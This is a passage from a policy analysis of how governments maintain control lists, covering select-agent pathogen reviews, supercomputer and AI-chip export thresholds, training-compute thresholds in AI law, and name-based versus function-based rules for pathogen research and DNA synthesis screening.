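CDC considered adding the Sin Nombre, Andes, Hantaan and Dobrava viruses, which are hantaviruses, a family carried by rodents. It left them off the list because they spread little from person to person and it was unclear whether they posed a severe threat. Regulating them would also have meant registering and inspecting more laboratories for no clear benefit. CDC cited the support of all nine commenters, but eight gave no reasons, so the case for leaving the viruses off rests on CDC's own assessment.

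Three commenters asked CDC to remove monkeypox virus from the list, or at least the more dangerous of its two variants, the one the rules cover. They pointed to an effective vaccine and low mortality, and one worried that the listing could slow the detection of outbreaks through wastewater testing. CDC replied that diagnostic laboratories are already exempt if they secure or destroy positive samples and report them. It said it needed more data and would reconsider the question in the next review.

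CDC gave similar answers to other requests. One commenter asked why the list did not include H2N2, the type of influenza behind the 1957 pandemic, and another wanted oversight of genetic material that could be used to create listed agents. A third argued that a tiered system based on risk should replace the list, because a list can no longer keep up with engineered or unknown threats. CDC answered that the law requires it to keep a list, but that it might consider further tiers next time.

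USDA's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda, Spring 2025* (2025) lists the last review as completed. If APHIS counts two years from the end of that review, the next one need not begin until around the start of 2027. CDC (2026) still counted 63 select agents and toxins in a February 2026 fact sheet. Meanwhile, the departments have continued to work on the rules for laboratories. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a notice of 8 September 2026 about a new form for reporting the discovery of unregistered agents. The notice did not propose changing the list.

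### The fast route for additions

An agency with good cause to act at once can issue an interim final rule without first publishing a proposal. It takes public comments afterwards, then confirms or amends the rule. CDC has added agents this way when it thought waiting would be dangerous.

In October 2005, CDC listed reconstructed forms of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, within weeks of scientists announcing that they had recreated it. On 17 November 2021, it added SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses, laboratory-made hybrids of the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak and the one that causes COVID-19. CDC published its final rule on the hybrids, with its reasons for listing them, on 3 March 2023, more than 15 months after laboratories became subject to the new entry. One commenter on the 2024 proposal opposed the listing, but CDC made no change.

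CDC also used an interim rule in September 2016 to list *Bacillus cereus* Biovar *anthracis*, a relative of the anthrax bacterium, and placed it in Tier 1. In its haste, CDC left the name out of another part of the regulations, which lists the Tier 1 agents that laboratories must report immediately. It corrected the mistake in the January 2017 rule in which it declined to remove *Brucella*.

These cases show that adding an agent to the list can be much faster than removing one. CDC can list a new agent within weeks of deciding that it is dangerous, whereas *Brucella* stayed on the list for nine years after CDC first proposed removing it. Some of this difference makes sense, because a laboratory may be handling a dangerous agent without select-agent oversight while officials debate whether to add it. Delaying a removal keeps the safeguards in place and burdens researchers, so it is harder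 to claim an emergency. This justifies a slower process for removals, with time to hear objections, but not three-year gaps in which nobody outside government is consulted.

### What listing costs research

The direct cost of listing *Brucella* was low, according to the departments' own figures. In July 2024, 112 of the 236 entities in the program were registered for at least one of the three species, but only three were registered for *Brucella* alone. CDC expected those three to leave the program and the other 109 to save nothing, because they would remain registered for other agents. It estimated the net saving to the government at less than $9,000.

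CDC estimated that a laboratory new to the program would face a one-time registration cost of about $29,000, based on 12 hours of staff time a week for eight months. This is probably too low because it leaves out security equipment and counts only wages, whereas CDC doubled wages to cover benefits and overhead when it estimated the cost of its own inspections. The calculations also contain at least one apparent error. CDC assumed that its staff spend three hours a week for six months reviewing an application, which is nearly 80 hours, but the saving it reported corresponds to 18 hours.

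The estimates also omit the scientists who never started working on *Brucella* because of the rules, and this may be the largest loss. APHIS described it but did not quantify it. The agency said the restrictions had effectively prevented vaccine trials in which infection spreads naturally among animals, and had limited studies of large animals. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, so shipping was prohibitively expensive for many laboratories, and reference and research laboratories shared fewer samples.

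APHIS cited the precedent of the fungus that causes Valley fever, which the departments removed from the list in October 2012. It said that more research had followed and that doctors had become more familiar with the disease. This is weak evidence, because APHIS gave no figures from before or after the removal. It also said that climate change was contributing to the disease in California, which could have drawn researchers anyway.

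Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the harm to research more systematically in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*. They examined papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus published before and after the two laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent, as a comparison. The numbers of papers and authors both rose after 2002, and more institutions worked together, which suggests that the laws did not simply drive scientists away.

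The researchers did find two negative effects. Authors left the select-agent field and were replaced more quickly than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The field also became less efficient, with American research funding per published paper rising roughly two- to fivefold.

Regulation may not explain all of that last figure. Funding for biodefence grew very quickly after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and some of the money went into building laboratories and developing vaccines and drugs, which produce few papers at first. A field whose funding rises suddenly may publish less per dollar even if its rules stay the same. The higher turnover of authors is somewhat better evidence of a regulatory burden, because the researchers had a comparison organism for it, but the new money could also have attracted people who soon moved on.

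The study also measured the combined effect of two laws on two high-profile agents. It cannot show how much listing hinders research on an agent like *Brucella*, which attracts less biodefence money and whose researchers mostly want to protect livestock and wildlife. The 2025 removal allows a more direct comparison, since researchers can compare changes in *Brucella* work with changes in work on similar agents that remain listed. Animal vaccine trials take years, so publications will not show much for some time.

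## Performance thresholds that technology overtakes

Drafters of a control list can set a numerical threshold for a computer or chip, such as a processing speed, and so avoid some of the judgment that goes into listing a pathogen. A manufacturer can compare the threshold with its own product data, and a licensing officer doesn't have to work out what the designer intended. Officials call lists built from such criteria "positive" lists. Like other detailed lists, they go out of date quickly, so governments need more officials to maintain them. Evans warns against treating the numbers as objective, because they result from negotiations among governments that have different enemies and protect different industries.

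### A single number for computers

Export controls on computers have tested this approach for more than three decades. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to control their export jointly. For seven years they used a list that named the ten or so fastest machines. The American government never published the terms, and manufacturers came to think its licensing decisions were arbitrary, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study funded largely by the Commerce Department.

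In June 1990 CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, adopted a general measure of computing power called composite theoretical performance, which rates a machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It counts several kinds of arithmetic and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles, so it can rate desktops and supercomputers on the same scale. In 1991 the United States and Japan defined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more.

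The rules soon treated makers of office workstations as supercomputer companies. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged President Clinton to raise the limit because the company's workstations exceeded it. A rule in the Federal Register (1994) raised the limit the following February.

From 1996, the United States sorted countries into four tiers. The performance limit for Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, became the main subject of dispute. The table draws on federal rules and two histories written for Congress: *Export Controls* (2000), by GAO, the congressional audit office, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), by McLoughlin and Fergusson.

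| Date | Limit | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Whether a machine was a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Whether a machine was a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |
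| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Whether a Tier 3 sale needed a licence |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. Goodman and colleagues observed that governments tended to put off a review until industry had built up considerable pressure, so some of the rise was catching up. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

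Officials also left outdated thresholds in other parts of the rules. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS level in a section on licence reviews while raising the main limit. A separate anti-terrorism entry still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor. The bureau kept that threshold and converted it to the new measure.

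### The drift factor

How far a threshold slips depends on two quantities. One is the revision lag, L, between a change in the world and the matching change in the rules in force. The other is the doubling time, T, of whatever the threshold measures. If growth is steady, the measured quantity multiplies during the lag by a drift factor:

drift factor = 2^(L/T)

Suppose officials measure the fastest mass-market computer and set a limit 50 per cent above its performance, but the limit takes effect two years later. If performance doubles every two years, the equivalent machine will by then be faster than the one they measured by a factor of 2^(2/2), or 2, and a third faster than the limit. If the next revision arrives two years after that, the factor will have reached 4. With a doubling time of one year, the factor would be 4 when the limit took effect and 16 by the next revision.

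Both two-year figures are realistic. The Defense and Energy departments carried out the assessment behind the 2006 measure in 2004, the United States proposed the measure at Wassenaar in April 2005, and the American rule took effect in April 2006. Later increases took varying amounts of time to go from the plenary to American law. The increase agreed in December 2009 was published 18 months later, in June 2011 (Federal Register, 2011). The December 2015 increase took nine months (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016), and the December 2021 changes took 14 months to appear in the Federal Register. Part of the delay came from a law requiring the President to send Congress a justification 60 days before changing the limit for Tier 3.

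Goodman and colleagues estimated in mid-1995 that governments could no longer control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that this threshold would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Their figures imply that the threshold would double about every two and a half years or faster.

A government can shorten the lag by reviewing its thresholds more often, and Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months. It can also set thresholds based on forecasts of the market. In August 2000, officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year.

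Forecasts can also be wrong, and in 2002 one led the United States to raise its limit before the technology had arrived. The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS rested on the computer industry's prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers within months. GAO checked the ten companies that the government had named as producers and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign availability. Its officials said industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for such studies. The United States had also acted alone, while other Wassenaar members still applied a limit of 28,000. They agreed to 190,000 that December, and American officials updated the control list itself to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's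 *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

Another solution is to tie the limit to an index, so that it moves without a new negotiation. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) proposed this for supercomputers on the grounds that fixed thresholds were already obsolete. Later versions would have set the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor, or at the speed of the slowest machine on the Top 500 list of the world's most powerful computers. An index could bring the lag close to zero. One American official objected that an index based on sales would follow the market and ignore national security. The objection is fair, because a computer is just as useful for designing a warhead when more people own one.

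### When no threshold works

Goodman and colleagues dealt with that objection by looking for two bounds. The lower bound is the power of the fastest computers that are too small, numerous and widely sold for governments to control their spread in practice. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding military uses that still require a computer whose spread governments can control. A sensible limit lies between the two.

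In mid-1995, the lower bound for a workable limit was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, still below the level needed for two groups of military applications. A group of weapons research and design tasks began at around 7,000, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles, began at around 10,000. But the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. After that, a limit low enough to cover the design work would also cover computers that nobody could control. Raising the limit on time does not help, because the range of workable limits is shrinking.

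Networked computing weakened the controls further, because the rating applied to one machine at a time. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters, groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem, with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in Tier 3. No single computer in such a cluster needed a licence. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put the added cost of linking the machines at only 10 to 30 per cent. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own cluster design while it was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers linked to weapons programmes.

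The controls were based on the assumption that a country without the right hardware could not do the work. Once ordinary parts were enough, a foreign laboratory mainly needed suitable programs and skilled staff, and a licence for a computer covers neither. When GAO asked experts whether governments could control the networking equipment instead, they replied that companies around the world already made it cheaply. Some of the software was free on the internet.

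Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made it impossible to control high-performance computers effectively, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine. There was some evidence for both views. Clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers of the time, were harder to run than to build, and did not suit problems that cannot be split into parts. But other problems split easily, and countries with plenty of skilled, inexpensive labour could manage the extra work. In any case, licensing was stopping very few sales. In 2001 the government approved 15 of the 16 licence applications for machines rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more.

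### Replacing the measure

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that the measure itself was out of date. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in bulk for sound and video. Counting these calculations could overstate a computer's scientific power by as much as a factor of two.

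The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on the long (64-bit) numbers scientists use, and weights them by processor type. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a series of numbers and were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, get a weight of 0.9. Other processors get 0.3. These weights are a rough estimate of how the two types compared in real use. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second), so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops before weighting, and an ordinary cluster above 2.5. In choosing this limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security took account of Chinese clusters of ordinary parts that were already among the world's 500 fastest computers.

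The new measure fitted the government's concern better, but some critics thought it only replaced one kind of speed with another. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had argued in 2001 that no single parameter could measure a system's performance. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of the old measure had replied that an imperfect benchmark everyone understood was better than none. Computer companies had also warned, according to GAO, that once the government fixed on a benchmark, designers could find ways around it, as later happened with AI chips.

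### AI chips built to fit the rules

In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The test included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together.

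About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100, the chip the rule was meant to stop, but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It met only one of the rule's two criteria, so it needed no licence. The slower links made large training runs somewhat less efficient.

The bureau responded a year later, in October 2023, by dropping the link-speed criterion and building the entry around two figures. Total processing performance is essentially the old score. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and it stops buyers from getting round the limit by using more, smaller chips. A chip fell into the stricter class if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second class, with lighter rules, covered other chips that scored at least 2,400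 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. Both figures are just below the second class. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at the calculations used in training, but it could read from memory faster than the H100, the company's leading chip in 2023. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, and the rule didn't measure it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to other chips with comparable memory or link speeds.

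The new test also caught Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, which scored above 4,800. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China.

The RTX 4090 and the H20 illustrate different problems. The RTX 4090 was a consumer product that exceeded a fixed limit because technology had improved. The drift factor describes this problem, and a government can fix it by raising the limit or exempting the product. With the H20, the rule measured the wrong thing. A higher limit would have let through more chips like it, and a lower one would have caught more gaming cards while leaving designers free to improve memory speed. Only a new criterion could help, but a company with a strong commercial reason can redesign a product faster than a government can rewrite a rule. Composite theoretical performance had both problems, which may be why officials kept raising the limit for years after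 experts had begun to criticise the measure.

Leaving a limit fixed while technology advances can be useful. American officials raised the old computer limits to release goods that had become ordinary. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. A fixed limit serves that aim better as chips improve, because the gap between what China can buy and what everyone else can buy grows each year.

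In January 2026 the bureau loosened the policy for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It began to consider applications to export them to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Memory bandwidth thus became a formal criterion more than three years after the first rule.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), focuses on customers and destinations. Exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But these companies could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. From November 2026 exporters also need a licence to supply the chips to a data centre that will give these companies access, directly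 or indirectly, to a significant volume of computing power. Data centres already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Buyers could already assemble a powerful computer by clustering uncontrolled parts, and with remote access they don't need to import any hardware.

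### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have also used training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which AI models deserve special attention. It has the usual advantages of a numerical threshold, since a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

The United States tried such a threshold for AI models in the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration. The rule introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control-list entry for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run a copy of it. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, notes that American controls on AI software have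 been narrow and argues that many broader ones would not work.

The control on model weights was never tested in practice, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and never enforced it. The rule's text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau formally removed it in the November 2026 rule.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, for a different purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't forbid anyone to train or sell the model.

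Training compute can drift very quickly. If the amount used for leading models doubles every six months, a one-year lag gives a drift factor of 4, and a two-year lag gives 16. A threshold meant for a handful of the most advanced models would then cover many ordinary ones. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a model below the threshold may in time be more capable than the models lawmakers meant to cover. The same threshold can therefore be too low for some models and too high for others. Training compute also leaves out the calculations a model performs when it answers a question, which can add a good deal to its ability.

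The Act allows for both kinds of change. It directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and mentions improved algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the AI Act itself. It consults experts from the member states and then adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Unlike at Wassenaar, a single government cannot block the change. The Commission can use the same procedure to add other benchmarks and indicators, so it can change what is measured as well as the threshold.

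California's 2025 law on frontier AI relies more on routine review. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a state agency to assess every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating. The agency can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

The European threshold is also less decisive in individual cases than an export limit, because the Act treats it as a presumption. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as its test results, the size and quality of its training data and its number of users. This brings back some of the judgment that a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid, but it lets the Commission correct a misclassification before the law is amended.

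## Listing pathogens by name or by function

Officials can check a chip against a processing-speed limit, but they have no such measure of how dangerous a microbe is. They can instead name the organism, as most entries on the select-agent list do, or describe what an organism, gene or experiment can do. Since 2012, American policy on risky research has moved from listing names towards describing functions. The rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA have gone back and forth between the two approaches.

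### What each definition catches and misses

A name is easy to check. A laboratory manager can search the freezer records for *Burkholderia mallei*, the bacterium that causes glanders in horses, and an inspector can confirm what is there. But a species can include both harmless and dangerous strains. *Characterization of Clinically-Attenuated Burkholderia mallei by Whole Genome Sequencing* (Schutzer, Schlater and colleagues, 2008) proposed a weakened strain of this bacterium as a candidate for exclusion from select-agent lists. Until officials approve such an exclusion, a laboratory has to guard the weakened strain as closely as a lethal one.

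Listing pathogens by name also leaves gaps. A dangerous relative of a listed species is not controlled until someone adds it to the list. A chimera, which combines parts of different organisms, may not clearly belong to any of them. CDC covered the SARS chimeras by giving them their own entry. Someone may also design a genetic sequence that matches no named organism.

A definition based on function can cover all of these cases, but someone has to know or predict the effects before the rule can apply.

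| Case | Rule based on names | Rule based on function |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened strain of a listed species | Covered unless officials exempt it | Not covered if researchers can show it is harmless |
| Dangerous relative of a listed species | Missed until officials add it | Covered once researchers recognise the danger |
| Chimera | Depends on how the entry treats modified organisms | Covered if experts expect the combination to be dangerous |
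| Synthetic sequence unlike any known agent | Missed | Covered in principle, but hard to recognise |

Biologists also rename organisms, so even a list of names needs updating. The 2024 select-agent rule changed the entry for Ebola virus to the genus *Ebolavirus*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Officials had also proposed changing "monkeypox virus" to "mpox virus" but decided against it.

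Most lists mix the two approaches. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) consists mainly of names, but some entries depend on what a strain does. It covers *Clostridium butyricum* only if the strain produces botulinum toxin, and *Clostridium perfringens* only if the type produces epsilon toxin. Food-testing laboratories can therefore ship other strains of *C. perfringens* as control samples, according to a footnote. The controls apply whether an agent is natural, modified or synthesised from scratch.

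The group controls any gene specific to a listed virus, but it controls a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus only if the gene is a significant hazard in itself or could give another organism the ability to cause disease, or increase that ability. The distinction is sensible because, as *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* points out, most genes in even the most dangerous bacteria, such as those that cause anthrax and plague, have little to do with what makes them dangerous. But an exporter has to judge what a bacterial gene could do in another organism, which a customs officer cannot check from a label.

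The American select-agent rules also cover nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or that encode a working form of a listed toxin. For viruses, this leaves out anything shorter than a whole genome, a gap that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* identifies as a key limitation of the program.

### The 2010 study of sequence-based rules

In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, warned that DNA synthesis was making pathogens easier to obtain. It also thought natural variation and genetic modification were making it less clear which organisms the names on the select-agent list covered. It suggested that experts consider replacing the list with a system based on properties predicted from genetic sequences, such as virulence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then asked the National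 Research Council, part of the National Academies, which scientific advances such a system would need.

The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) found that a system for predicting a microbe's danger from its genome was not possible and would not become possible "in the usefully near future". Whether a microbe causes disease depends on its host and environment as well as its genes, and nobody could predict traits such as transmissibility from a genome with the certainty a regulation needs. Danger is also a matter of degree, since a microbe may be highly virulent but spread poorly, or spread easily but cause only mild illness. Officials also list agents partly because of factors that are not in the genome, such as whether a vaccine exists. The report concluded that experience with an agent would remain the only reliable guide to its hazard.

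The committee distinguished predicting what a sequence does from classifying it. Software can assign a new sequence to a family of known sequences without establishing its function. The committee therefore proposed keeping the list of names and drawing a "brighter line" around each one. The line would specify how many of an agent's parts must be present ("content") and how similar each part must be to the known version ("distance").

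Suppose a DNA company receives an order for most of a viral genome, with several genes altered. Under the proposal, the company would check the order against a minimum list of parts for each listed virus and measure how far each part had changed. It could then determine whether the order legally counted as a select agent, but not whether the virus would work. A dangerous virus unlike any on the list would pass the check.

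The committee proposed a "yellow flag" system for sequences that are not select agents but could help someone build a threat. Scientists would keep a central database of these sequences and add experimental evidence about their functions as it appeared. Reviewers would decide which sequences to flag. Because the system would have no regulatory force, its managers could update it faster than officials can amend the select-agent list.

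The committee recommended neither scheme because it had not studied the costs, but it did recommend that the government clearly define which sequences fall under each name. It also opposed any research programme to predict pathogenicity solely to support the regulations, since a method that can identify a dangerous genome can also help someone design one. It thought reliable prediction might be decades away, and possibly more than a century.

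### What has changed in prediction

AI has since solved parts of the problem. Models can predict a protein's shape from its sequence and design new proteins. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that scientists from several universities warned in 2026 that current models can also forecast how pathogens evolve, and that a Stanford team reported in August that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. The committee's longest estimate now looks much too cautious.

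Regulators still have no reliable tool for determining what an unfamiliar sequence does. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) write in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that researchers have begun developing software to screen DNA orders by predicted function, but that none of it is ready for use. Sequence design may have advanced faster than function prediction because a designer can make many candidates, test them and keep the few that work. A regulator has to judge each sequence correctly, usually without a laboratory test.

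The committee's worry about misuse has also become more pressing. Bettelheim and Owens report that experts are concerned that training models on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Developers of screening tools that predict function would probably want much the same data.

### Research policy moves from agents to outcomes

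The 2012 American policy on "dual use research of concern" used both names and functions. It applied to a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A 2014 policy used the same tests and gave universities and other institutions their own duties. No coronavirus was among the 15, so neither policy covered experiments that made a coronavirus more transmissible.

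Guidance from 2017 defined potential pandemic pathogens by function, based on how easily they were likely to spread among people and how severe a disease they were likely to cause. The 2024 policy kept both listing by name and defining by function. One category paired a longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes, and another covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House released the replacement on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

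*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". Its seven outcomes closely follow those of the 2012 policy, but it drops the list of agents and applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. The government will not fund a project that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

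The outcomes include changing which hosts an agent can infect and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also names one technology, mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

A scientist working on an organism outside the 2012 list could see at once that the policy did not apply. Under the 2026 policy, every applicant for federal life-science funding must decide whether the work could produce a banned outcome, confirm that judgment in writing and keep reassessing it. A potential outcome is one that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

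Some scientists who want stricter oversight also dislike the wording, according to SEJ's news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported both comments in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). ASM also objected that the policy defined its categories too broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

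The project suspensions of 2025 show that a rule with a broad definition instead of a list can reach well beyond the pandemic viruses that prompted it. According to 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects that agencies suspended that year concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies suspended these projects under the executive order, before the new policy and its review body existed, so later decisions may be narrower.

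The policy gave funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the independent review body are in place. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies if a scientist proposes to make the designed agent. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

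In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also proposes to reduce the role of lists in its laboratory safety rules. The draft policy would extend the rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, and would move the tables that sort microbes into risk groups from an appendix into separate guidance. NIH could then probably reclassify a microbe without amending the policy.

The select-agent rules and export controls remain in force alongside the research policy. It makes sense for these rules to list pathogens by name, because an inspector or customs officer has to identify what is in a freezer or a parcel. A funding agency can judge research by function because it reads a plan for the experiment, which normally describes the result the scientist hopes to achieve.

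### Which DNA sequences count as dangerous

Companies that make DNA to order screen what customers request, so they need to know which sequences to look for. The US government has changed its guidance on this several times since 2010. The 2010 guidance recommended that suppliers look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs (the units of double-stranded DNA) unique to regulated agents, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

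In 2023 the department replaced this with a definition based on function. A "sequence of concern" became any sequence that contributes to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not it comes from a regulated agent. One reason, according to the Federal Register notice (2023), was that such a sequence may cause harm when someone introduces it into a new genetic setting. Both versions were recommendations, so suppliers could interpret them as they saw fit.

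The 2024 screening framework had more force because it required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. For the time being, it also went back to defining sequences of concern by the names of regulated agents. According to a guide for suppliers from the Center for Health Security (2025), a sequence was of concern if its closest database match belonged to a regulated agent, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism. The government planned to broaden the definition by 13 October 2026, using better evidence about which sequences contribute to disease and better methods for assessing unknown ones.

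The exception for identical sequences reduces false alarms, but it can exempt harmful sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, which describes building a test set for screening software, reports that some segments of virulence factors, which help a microbe cause disease, exactly matched sequences in unregulated organisms. It warns that such a match does not make a sequence benign. Stricter screening, however, can cause false alarms. One tool flagged a fragment of a virus that infects bacteria because 63 base pairs resembled part of a protein from chikungunya virus.

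*Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared several screening tools and found that they agreed on 80.5 per cent of test sequences overall, but on only 52.8 per cent of those from dangerous organisms. Most of the difference came from genes that the researchers classed as optional to flag, especially in fungi. There was real disagreement over 4.4 per cent of the sequences. A name-based rule would treat many of the optional genes as suspect because of the organism they come from, even though scientists don't know what some of them do.

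The October 2026 date passed while the government was still replacing the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the White House issued a new policy on 5 November, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a single strand. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not apply to privately funded buyers.

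The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test the screening tools. NIST will therefore strongly influence how far the definition depends on function, and it should be able to update the details between the policy's reviews, which happen every four years. That would give the policy some of the flexibility that the National Research Council wanted from its yellow-flag system. But NIST's work depends on funding, and a later administration can change the policy.

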